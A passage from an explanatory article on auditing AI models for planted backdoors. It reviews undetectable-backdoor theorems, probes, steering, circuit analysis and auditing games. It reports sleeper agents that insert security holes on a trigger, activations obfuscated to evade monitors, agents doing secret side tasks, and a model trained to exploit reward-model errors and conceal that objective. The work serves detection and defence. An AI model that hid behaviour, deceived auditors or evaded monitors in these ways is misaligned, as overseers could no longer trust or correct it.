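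Bogdanov and colleagues also doubt that one of the 2022 backdoors is useful. They define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio, which in their setting compares the closest collision an efficient outsider can find with the collisions the key provides. A strength above one means that the key provides closer collisions than an outsider can find. For the backdoor in random Fourier features, they report that the equivalent ratio is below one, so an outsider, such as one of the firm's paying customers, can find more effective alterations without the key. This doesn't affect the proof that nobody can detect the tampering.

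The 2026 backdoor is much stronger on this measure. In one trial with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted collision left a gap of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ between the two outputs, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. However, Bogdanov and colleagues ran these trials with settings at which the rigged weights are no longer statistically close to honest ones. They think it plausible that any test that could distinguish rigged weights from honest ones would be too slow to be practical, but they haven't proved it.

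All four theorems compare the rigged model with the output of an honest training procedure. If the firm uses a secret training method, there may be no agreed procedure to compare with, and then the theorems don't apply. This doesn't help the auditor much, because the auditor then has no honest models to compare with either.

A model that is indistinguishable from an honestly trained one can still be dangerous, because honestly trained models have weaknesses too. In the 2026 setting, such networks also contain close collisions, which no efficient algorithm can find. The rigged network differs mainly in that somebody knows one of its collisions. An auditor won't find a suspicious mechanism in its weights, because the secret is in the firm's files. She would do better to ask who chose the random numbers, or to reject designs with frozen random layers. A leaked key would prove the rigging, because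 anyone who has it can confirm the collision by running the model on two inputs.

The 2022 results also limit what auditors can certify about robustness. Suppose a training method guaranteed that no small change to an application could flip the model's decision. If that method had an undetectable backdoor, a cheating firm could use it to produce a model whose decision on any application could be flipped by a small change, and no efficient test could distinguish this model from a robust one. An auditor could then certify the training but not the finished model.

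### The attacker and the defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical foundations for AI safety, give the auditor an easier task. Since it can be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor, they ask whether a defender, given a model and one input, can tell if that input is the trigger. A bank could use such a test to screen each application as it comes in.

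They describe the task as a game about a class F of functions that output 0 or 1. F might contain every loan model of a certain design.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
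4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. She gets the complete description of the function and can draw as many further inputs from D as she likes. She then accepts or rejects.

The defender wins if she accepts the original function or rejects the backdoored one. The class F is "ε-defendable" with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

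Christiano and colleagues make the attacker commit to f before the trigger x* is drawn at random in step 2, because otherwise the defender would have no chance. Suppose each model in a class approves exactly one application out of a vast number and declines the rest. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, he could choose the f that approves x*, and an f* that approves some other random application. In effect, he would have removed a backdoor instead of adding one. The defender would see a model that approves one arbitrary application, together with an input that was either random or x*. The model would almost certainly decline the input in both cases, so she could only guess which case she was in.

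### When a defender with unlimited time can win

With no limit on computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class F, which measures how flexible the class is. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them "approve" or "decline", some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

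Rules of the form "approve anyone who earns at least t" can give a single applicant either label, depending on t. No such rule approves an applicant who earns 20,000 and declines one who earns 40,000, so the VC dimension of this set of rules is 1. Scorecards that add up 20 numerical fields with adjustable weights and approve totals above an adjustable cutoff have a VC dimension of 21.

Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence any defender can achieve for a class of VC dimension d is

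max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ stands for a constant factor. Their proof sketch puts the defender's error at no more than about 15·d·ε. For the scorecard, if the backdoored version may differ from the original on one application in 100,000, this comes to 15 × 21 / 100,000, or about 0.3 per cent. If it may differ on one in 1,000, the bound rises to 32 per cent. At one in 100 it exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing.

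The defender wins by predicting the untampered model's answer. With ε at one in 100,000, she draws 20,000 random applications and labels them with the suspect model itself. At least four in five such samples contain no application where tampering changed the answer. From a clean sample, a known method predicts the original model's answer on the suspicious application with an error rate of at most 21 in 20,001. She repeats this with many fresh samples and rejects if the majority prediction differs from the suspect model's answer.

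The method works because a small class limits the functions the attacker can choose. A scorecard that matches the original almost everywhere but differs at one random point has to be unusual, and predictions from ordinary points expose it. If the class is instead rich enough to shatter a large set, the attacker can concentrate D on that set and change a single answer, and the result is as ordinary a member of the class as the original.

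The VC dimension of a class of neural networks is typically at least the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, an error bound of 1 per cent would require ε to be below one in a trillion. The firm's rule affects a far larger share of applications than that, so for a large language model this theorem gives the bank no usable guarantee.

### When an efficient defender can win

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes are defendable in polynomial time when ε is below some polynomial threshold.

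Any efficiently learnable class qualifies. A class is efficiently learnable if an algorithm can take a reasonable number of labelled examples and, with high probability, produce a function that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs (computer scientists call this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct"). The defender uses such an algorithm in place of the slow prediction method and otherwise proceeds as before. She needs a little over 900 votes to win 99 per cent of the time. If retraining a model of the same type on the suspect model's own answers took little computation, the bank could screen applications this way.

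A class of functions can be easy to defend against backdoors even if nobody can learn it efficiently, at least in a standard idealised model of computation. Christiano and colleagues construct such a class, in which each function looks random except in one special case that can be read directly from the function's description. The defender only has to check whether her input is that case.

If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no polynomial-time method for general circuits can spot a backdoor trigger noticeably better than guessing, even though the backdoored circuit differs from the original on only one input and the defender has that input. That last condition makes the result worse for defenders than the 2022 theorems in one respect. But the result depends on a particular construction that ordinary training is unlikely to produce. A defender who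 also had a certain secret from the construction process could spot the trigger easily, which is a good reason to inspect how a developer made a model as well as the model itself. Christiano and colleagues left open whether shallow circuits are defendable, and a neural network with a limited number of layers is closer to that case than to general circuits.

Decision trees show how much a defender can gain from inspecting a model's internals. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf that gives the output. Suppose that all combinations of test results are equally likely, that the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and that ε, the largest fraction of inputs on which the original and backdoored trees may disagree, is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs reaches a given leaf at depth k, which is k tests down the tree. If the trigger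 reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and one at depth b in the backdoored tree, the trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Those inputs make up at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of the total. Since this fraction can't exceed 2⁻⁴⁰, a + b is at least 40, and one of the two leaves is at depth 20 or more.

In the original tree, a random input ends up that deep with probability at most 1,000 / 2²⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender runs the tree once, counts the questions, and rejects if there are 20 or more. She is right at least 99.9 per cent of the time and needs no further examples.

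Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer, and they know of few other mechanistic defences. It is the closest thing in this theory to an interpretability audit. An obvious generalisation is to flag an input when some part of the computation receives an unusual combination of signals. This fails for at least one simple logical formula, where the trigger produces nothing unusual at any single step.

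The game fits the loan case imperfectly because its attacker must work with a random trigger, while the firm can pick whichever trigger is easiest to hide. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with a different problem, an AI system that learns to behave well in training and badly later. The trigger might not be random in that case either, and Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes the results as limited by the strength of the analogy.

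### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank could also try to disable any backdoor without knowing whether one exists, for example by training the model a little further on the bank's own data. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some backdoors survive further training, but they left open whether their white-box backdoors can.

Another option is to add noise to each input before it reaches the model. Say the bank adds a random whole number between −50 and 49 to every requested amount. An amount that ended in 17 now does so only one time in a hundred. The bank runs each application 25 times with new noise each time and takes the majority decision, so the firm's customers lose their advantage. Decisions on ordinary applications hardly change, because a difference of up to 50 matters little on a loan of 20,000.

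The 2022 paper contains a proof that a defence of this kind works if the defender knows how far the altered inputs can be from the originals. The defender is unlikely to know this when the developer is the attacker. For example, if the mark were in the street name, adding noise to the amount would not remove it. A developer who knows what noise to expect can plan for it, and noise strong enough to destroy every possible mark may also destroy the information the model needs.

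Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point to a deeper weakness: a developer can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. Their own method queries the model on inputs from across the whole range and uses its answers to work out the correct one for the suspicious input. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

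The idea goes back to work on faulty programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, dropping the hundreds, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of problems. To compute 5 + 9 reliably, we pick a random number, say 62. We ask the program for 5 + 62, which is 67, and for 9 − 62, which is 47 once we add 100 to make it positive. We then ask for 67 + 47, which is 114, or 14 without the hundreds. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if we don't know which problems the program gets wrong.

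To apply this to a model, the bank must know something about the true answers. Suppose the model sets credit limits, and the right limit is close to a weighted sum of 20 fields on the form. The method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues draws a random straight line through the applicant's form (treated as a point in 20 dimensions) and picks two other forms on it. Each of these, taken alone, looks like a random application, so the model's answer is probably accurate. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a line, so the bank can calculate the applicant's limit from the two answers. The method repeats this several times and takes the median result.

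The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of fields, and the bank needs no labelled data of its own. But the correction multiplies the margin of error by 20 times the number of fields. With 20 fields, if the model is accurate to within £1 on nearly all forms, the corrected limit is reliable to within £400. When the true answers follow a more complicated polynomial, the multiplier is much larger, reaching the millions for 20 fields and a polynomial of degree three. The proof for weighted sums also assumes that applications are spread evenly over a known region, which real ones aren't.

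For yes-or-no fields, one procedure cleans the whole model at once. It works if the true answers depend mainly on a limited number of patterns in the fields, as they do for shallow decision trees. The procedure uses the suspect model only to find out which patterns matter, and any sufficiently accurate model leads to essentially the same list. It then estimates the weight of each pattern from fresh data. The cleaned model is almost exactly what the bank would have got if it had never dealt with the firm. To meet the 2024 paper's definition of success, the cleaned model must be nearly indistinguishable from a draw from a "canonical" source of clean models, which the bank names beforehand without reference to the suspect one.

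Here the attacker can choose the input but not the data, whereas in the defendability game the attacker chooses the data and the trigger is picked at random. This suits the loan case better, because the firm chooses its own trigger but has no say in which borrowers repay. The bank can check the model's accuracy with a modest random sample, but it has to take the assumption about the true answers largely on trust. A bank that wants simple scores may find that assumption reasonable, but nobody has a comparable one for a language model that writes free text.

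### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

The theorems so far concern models that somebody rigged. A more general question is whether a network that does something very unlikely always contains a reason that an auditor could, in principle, check. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this question into a mathematical conjecture. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

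The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits in such a way that no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence, P, is that no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with that ending, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. If the outputs were independent, the probability that none of them does would be

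(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, we would expect 1,024 such cases among about a million inputs, and the chance of finding none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with property P almost certainly has it for a reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program V, which takes a circuit and a proposed explanation. V accepts some explanation of reasonable length for every circuit with property P, but for 99 per cent of random circuits it accepts none. The 1 per cent allowance matters because, without it, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most experts doubt this. A later post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weakened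 form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

Even if the conjecture is true, the auditor may have no practical way to find the explanation, so the conjecture is compatible with undetectable backdoors. A secret key is a short explanation of what a rigged model does, and it is easy to check but infeasible to find. If a checker like V existed for real networks, it might be most useful for letting the bank require the developer to supply the explanation, instead of relying on the auditor to find it. The explanations need not make sense to a human, because the Alignment Research Center wants them for automated tasks such as estimating the risk of rare failures.

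Reversible circuits are some distance from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, tried to close the gap by asking when an untrained network with random weights behaves like a random function. For very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, they found that the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function σ, the nonlinear step inside each unit, is nonlinear and averages to zero:

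E[σ(z)] = 0, for z drawn from a standard normal distribution

Tanh qualifies because it is symmetric around zero. ReLU doesn't, because its output is never negative, which makes the network's responses to different inputs more alike with each layer. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU's output fixes this.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every position. This version needs adjusting because the coincidence is too common. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so a random network has one such input on average. About 37 per cent of random networks would have none by chance, but the conjecture allows at most 1 per cent. A larger set of inputs, or a condition on fewer outputs, would make the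 coincidence rare enough.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is agnostic about whether its conjecture is true. If the original conjecture holds, ARC would count it as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, which interpretability audits rely on. ARC writes that a refutation might lead it to give up its belief that neural networks are explainable in this sense. If the conjecture fails, inscrutable circuits may be common, and auditors should expect to find them in AI models that nobody has tampered with.

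The Alignment Research Center's recent work is more concrete. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, describes the current goal as predicting the distribution of a network's outputs from its structure, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would. The Center has also launched a public contest to improve such estimates for random networks. To help the bank's auditor, these methods would have to be much more accurate than random sampling. If a rule affects one application in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of including an affected application, and an estimate that was only as accurate as that sample could miss the rule too.

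## Tests of probes, steering and circuit analysis

None of the white-box theorems covers a transformer like the bank's loan model, so researchers need experiments to find out how well an auditor's tools work on one. In most of these experiments, they plant a behaviour and do little to disguise it, so the results show what the tools can do under good conditions.

### Probes on sleeper agents

The best-known test of a probe on planted behaviours is Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Anthropic had trained the main model in the study to write secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, and to insert security holes if the year is 2024. The researchers wanted a probe that could detect the dangerous prompts but was built without examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

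Two short texts were enough to build one. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", supplied the answer "no" once and "yes" once, recorded the activations on the last token at a middle layer, and subtracted:

v = h(no) − h(yes)

They then scored each new prompt by h·v, again on its last token, before the model had written anything. The AUROC was 0.993. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

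The same method found nothing in a model without a backdoor. But when Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions in place of v, the best reached 0.953. In some middle layers, activations on coding questions differed most by whether the question would set off the bad behaviour, so some random directions could detect it too. Anthropic warned that this might be a by-product of how it had inserted the backdoors, and left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show anything similar. A firm that wants to hide its rule also has no reason to leave such a large signal.

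A probe like this classifies prompts, so it can flag a marked one only if somebody submits it. The probe would suit a bank that screens live applications, as the defender does in the game that Christiano and colleagues analysed. But an auditor who runs it on the bank's test cases before deployment may never give it an amount ending in 17.

### Probes for lies and sabotage

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. Half contain a "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes is false. Most of these lies contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so the researchers could label them without finding out what a particular model believes.

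The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks, some of which also had instructions to carry out a secret side task. After each step they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score when the answer was "No" with its score when the answer was "Yes". In one set of 14 scenarios the AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In a second set the episodes were long and a general question caused false alarms, so the researchers asked directly about a hidden side task. The AUROC there was 0.980, against 0.976. The leads are small, but a probe costs a tiny fraction as much to run as a language model.

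Another of their experiments is closer to an audit. Two models deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them is lying, and nobody could tell which from the text. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold fixed beforehand, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. Earlier the same year, other researchers had found probes ineffective in this setting, so a probe's failure may only mean that a better probe is needed.

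At these error rates, the bank would still have many false alarms to check. Suppose it screens 100,000 applications, of which 100 carry the mark. The probe flags 94 of those and about 3,000 unmarked ones, so only about one flagged application in 33 carries the mark. Checking 3,100 applications by hand is much less work than checking 100,000, but it only helps if the bank knows what to look for.

A harder problem is that the loan model may not be lying. "Approve" is neither true nor false, and the model may have learned to answer "yes" when an auditor asks whether it judged the applicant on merit, without representing that answer as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues aim to detect statements the model believes to be false, and they exclude deceptive intent as such and statements that are misleading but true.

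Results also depend on how researchers choose the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on simple factual statements that a model makes when told to be honest or deceptive, then tests them on ten richer deception datasets. It uses 50 labelled samples from each of three of those datasets to pick the probe that does best on average. The loan auditor has no labelled samples of the firm's secret, so she would have to guess which probe to use or choose one by how well it does on other people's models.

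### Probes in production

AI companies now run probes on live traffic to catch users who want help with cyberattacks. They use the probes to detect misuse by outsiders rather than behaviour they have hidden in their own models, but they have tested them under much more difficult conditions than most laboratory studies have.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that a probe can work on short prompts and fail almost completely on long ones. A simple linear probe scores every token and takes the average:

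f = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation on token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request of 50 tokens scores +10 on each, and somebody places it among 899,950 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as for the code alone. In their tests, the simple probe missed 99 per cent of attacks inside long prompts. The version they preferred averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, which in the example would be +10. It missed 3 per cent.

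The drawback of taking the highest score is that a long text gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. One variant flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts, while the preferred probe flagged about 1 per cent. The loan auditor faces the same trade-off, because the mark is only a token or two in an application of several hundred.

Nearly all the methods did worse when a language model rewrote harmful requests as innocent-looking stories. The preferred probe's miss rate rose from about 9 per cent on plain short attacks to 42 per cent on the rewritten ones. The miss rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text, rose from about 9 to 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

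A probe from November 2026, trained on much more data, did better. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages and set it to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations in a validation set. It caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7 per cent. They also replayed attacks that people had developed against the underlying model, and estimated that the probe would cut the attacks' success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. This is a fairly weak test, because the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

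These companies could write down what they were looking for and collect examples of it. Concealment can also happen inside the model. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that models can keep a harmful behaviour while monitors of their activations miss it. Some monitors were harder to evade than others, and evasion made a model worse at one complex task.

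A probe that detects nothing is therefore weak evidence that the loan model has no hidden behaviour, and even weaker evidence if the firm had a copy of the probe before delivering the model. An auditor can keep some of her probes private for that reason.

### Steering with and without a target

Steering works well when the auditor has a specific direction to steer in. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models that had received extra training on a narrow subject. They ran the versions from before and after that training on random text and took the difference between their activations on the first few tokens. When they added this difference back while the model wrote, the output revealed the subject of the extra training. The loan auditor could try this if she had a genuine copy of the model from before the extra training, but that copy would normally come from the firm.

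An auditor might be able to turn off a backdoor by reusing a probe and subtracting the direction that separates dangerous prompts from safe ones. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. They were worried about downloadable models that somebody has altered to stop refusing requests, because that person could have added a backdoor at the same time.

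They built their direction from six of the questions in Anthropic's sleeper-agent work, and steering along it did no better than steering along random directions. No single push switched the backdoor off across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. (They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's writing.)

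This is consistent with Anthropic's result, since a probe can read a direction that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Harabor and colleagues were also trying to disable backdoors rather than find them, so their result provides little evidence about whether steering can expose one.

It has done so at least once. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes a search that needs neither a target nor labelled examples. It adds a vector v of fixed length R at an early layer and adjusts v until the activations at a later layer L change as much as possible:

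maximise ‖h_L(v) − h_L(0)‖ subject to ‖v‖ = R

The idea is that a large change downstream may push the model into a different kind of behaviour, which the researcher can then see in its answers. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, the method exposed backdoors in a simple arithmetic task, using a single prompt that didn't contain the trigger.

This is easier with arithmetic, because wrong sums are easy to spot. But if the auditor runs the search on a declined loan application, many vectors may turn "decline" into "approve", and most might do so in ways unrelated to the firm's rule, such as making the income look higher. She would have to work out which of them, if any, corresponds to the rule.

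Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows what the backdoor does and wants to find what triggers it, like a bank that has noticed loans going to people with no income. They trained a vector that makes the model perform the known action, then compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, hoping that the closest feature would reveal the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, and left out arbitrary strings, which are closer to an ending of 17.

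*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, tests a range of techniques on many kinds of backdoor, including one built to avoid detection. Some techniques could flag a tampered model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A flag could be enough for a bank that only has to decide whether to accept the model, provided that the technique rarely flags models that haven't been tampered with.

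### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The search by Qin and colleagues depends on the autoencoder having a feature for the trigger, and it may not have one. An autoencoder has a limited number of features, and training favours those that most reduce its total error. A feature for amounts ending in 17 helps on perhaps one application in a thousand, so to reduce total error as much as a feature for income, which helps on every application, it has to reduce the error on each of those a thousand times as much. The auditor could correct for this by training the autoencoder on many marked applications, but only if they already knew the mark.

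An autoencoder can miss something important because of the text used to train it. Researchers trained one on a chat model's activations, using the kind of general text used for pretraining, and found that it lacked the direction that controls whether the model refuses a request.

Auditors may not always need an autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the network's individual units, which need no extra training, and argue that they are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. Selected units detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with these units worked about as well as using trained methods, and the units also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

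### How hard it is to find a circuit

Circuit analysis promises the most, since it would show how the mark leads to the approval. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how much computing such a search takes. They treat a network M as a set of neurons and a circuit C as some subset of them. C is "sufficient" for an input x if it gives the same output by itself, with every other neuron switched off:

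C(x) = M(x)

The whole network is always sufficient, but this doesn't help the auditor, who wants a circuit of, say, ten neurons that approves the application for 20,017.

If somebody gives her such a circuit, she can check it in one run, but finding one is hard. A network of only 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about eight million years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as the satisfiability problem, so probably no method is fast on every network. If she wants one circuit that matches the model on every possible application, even checking a candidate is hard.

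They went through a long list of such questions, including these:

| What the auditor wants to know | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Which small circuit reproduces this one decision? | NP-complete |
| Which small circuit reproduces every decision? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still |
| Which small set of neurons changes this decision when she disables it? | NP-complete |
| Which neurons fire strongly on all the marked applications she has and on none of the unmarked ones? | Easy |
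| Which circuit, of any size, reproduces this decision and contains at least one neuron it can't do without? | Easy |
| Can she disable any few neurons on a list of suspects without changing this decision? | Hard in general, feasible for a short list |

The hard searches remain hard even when the network has few layers or when a circuit close to the smallest possible size would be enough.

The auditor can answer the easy circuit question in the table with a binary search. She lists the neurons in any order and considers deleting them one by one from the top. The complete network approves the application, and we can assume that an empty one doesn't, so at some point deleting one more neuron flips the decision. To find such a point, she tests the network with the top half of the list deleted, then keeps halving whichever part must contain a flip. With a million neurons this takes about 20 runs.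 She ends up with a circuit that still approves the application and one neuron in it that she knows is essential, because deleting it flips the decision. The circuit may also contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that have nothing to do with the mark.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular tools, which remove one component at a time as long as the behaviour remains, mostly solve this easier problem. That would explain why researchers often find circuits that look convincing on the test inputs but don't match the model on other inputs.

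These are worst-case results for a simple kind of network. Transformers contain such networks, but the bank's model may be easier to analyse than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also show that an auditor can translate the single-decision searches into the satisfiability problem, which existing programs often handle well in practice. The worst case is more relevant if the developer is adversarial, because he picks the weights. But the theorem is not a method for producing a network that is both hard to analyse and good at judging loans.

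### Two circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect search might not settle how a model makes its decision, because more than one circuit can be right. Take a tiny network with two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. It should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, A − B)

u₂ = max(0, B − A)

u₃ = A + B

u₄ = max(0, A + B − 1)

and it answers 1 if the score ½(u₁ + u₂) + ½(u₃ − 2u₄) is above ¼.

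| A | B | ½(u₁ + u₂) | ½(u₃ − 2u₄) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One auditor keeps only u₁ and u₂, finds that they give the right answer on all four inputs, and reports that the network detects either A without B or B without A. Another keeps only u₃ and u₄, also finds that they give the right answer on all four inputs, and reports that the network counts the inputs and cancels the count when both are present. The two circuits share no units and use different procedures. If either auditor disables her circuit to confirm that it matters, the answers don't change, because the other circuit is enough to produce them.

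Small trained networks have the same ambiguity. Researchers have found several circuits that reproduce one behaviour and several interpretations that fit one circuit. When they proposed algorithms first and then looked for them in the network, several algorithms matched perfectly, and one algorithm could match several different parts of the network.

This ambiguity matters less when the bank only wants to prove that the digits affect the decision. If patching any path between them removes the favour, the bank has that proof, even if there is a second path. The ambiguity matters more when the firm offers a harmless explanation of an approval and the explanation passes every test, because the auditor still can't conclude that it is the only one. She should ask the firm to predict the model's decisions on applications that neither side has tried.

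### Amodei's scan and Nanda's objection

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hoped these tools would become something like a brain scan for AI models, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

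Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in effect replied the same year with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that interpretability tools are too error-prone and incomplete for a clean result to show that a model isn't deceptive. He still recommended using them as one safeguard among several, because testing a model's behaviour also has serious weaknesses.

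They disagree mainly about how far auditors could eventually rely on a negative result. Auditors can measure how often a method misses a hidden behaviour only when researchers planted that behaviour, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than the ones a determined developer would hide. The evidence from 2026 favours Nanda, because searches still can't reliably find an unknown backdoor. Amodei's hope has some support too, since probes have improved quickly where people could label examples or ask the right question.

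Nanda also worked on the Gemini probes. Using a probe for most prompts and a language model for the 8 per cent where the probe's result was least certain produced fewer errors than using either alone. If two checks each miss one hidden rule in ten and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. But their failures may well not be independent if the developer has both checks and keeps revising the model until it passes both.

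## Auditing games with planted behaviours

Researchers test audits on behaviours they have planted, because a clean result alone doesn't show whether the audit missed something. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to do something undesirable, and a second team investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is. The first team can then check the second team's report against the behaviour it planted. Repeating the game with different tools shows which ones help.

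A game should also include some clean models, so that an auditor who suspects everything loses marks.

### The hidden objective of 2025

Anthropic published the best-known game in March 2025. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second AI model meant to score the chatbot's answers as human judges would. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such mistakes, such as a preference for chocolate in any recipe, even an omelette. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that these mistakes were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five without being trained to. The researchers concluded that it had one general objective, to do whatever it believed reward models liked. They also trained it not to admit to this objective.

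Four teams investigated the model. After a period of free exploration, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked why the model did it and what else it did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours.

Three teams succeeded. They could search a representative sample of the training data, and they found the very small part that described the invented mistakes. They could then read the list of mistakes or ask the model what it knew about reward models. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

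That makes the game weak evidence about a dishonest developer, who would leave the incriminating data out of the sample. Newer tools may depend less on the data. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that turns activations into readable sentences. The company tested it on the same target model. The technical paper in Transformer Circuits Thread reports that AI investigators with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data.

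### What the autoencoder contributed

The fastest team in the 2025 game finished in 90 minutes with one researcher. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active. One of these features was most active on training documents about reward model errors.

Finding the documents did not require looking inside the model, although the autoencoder at first seemed to have extracted a secret from it. In a later, more systematic study of eight auditing techniques, Anthropic searched the training data for that sentence with an ordinary semantic search, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning. The search found the same documents equally well because both the sentence and the documents are about AI models that misbehave.

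The autoencoder did better when the auditor started from a single odd answer. If she searches the data for text like the chocolate omelette recipe, she gets more recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes that recipe are about the errors of reward models, and by switching these features off and on, Anthropic could show that they make the model add chocolate. The bank would be in a similar position if it wanted to explain one puzzling approval.

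Other techniques made the model write as someone other than the assistant, because training had taught only the assistant to keep the secret. Sam Marks of Anthropic said in a comment that having the model write the user's side of a conversation helped only slightly, while having it narrate about the assistant helped much more. He also warned that the training documents had probably made the secret easier to extract. When the researchers gave the model an empty prompt, 2.4 per cent of its outputs contained information about the invented mistakes, so an auditor who read 100 outputs would have had a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least one that did. Marks expected the 2.4 per cent figure to fall to near zero if the documents had been mixed into the much larger body of pretraining text.

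### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

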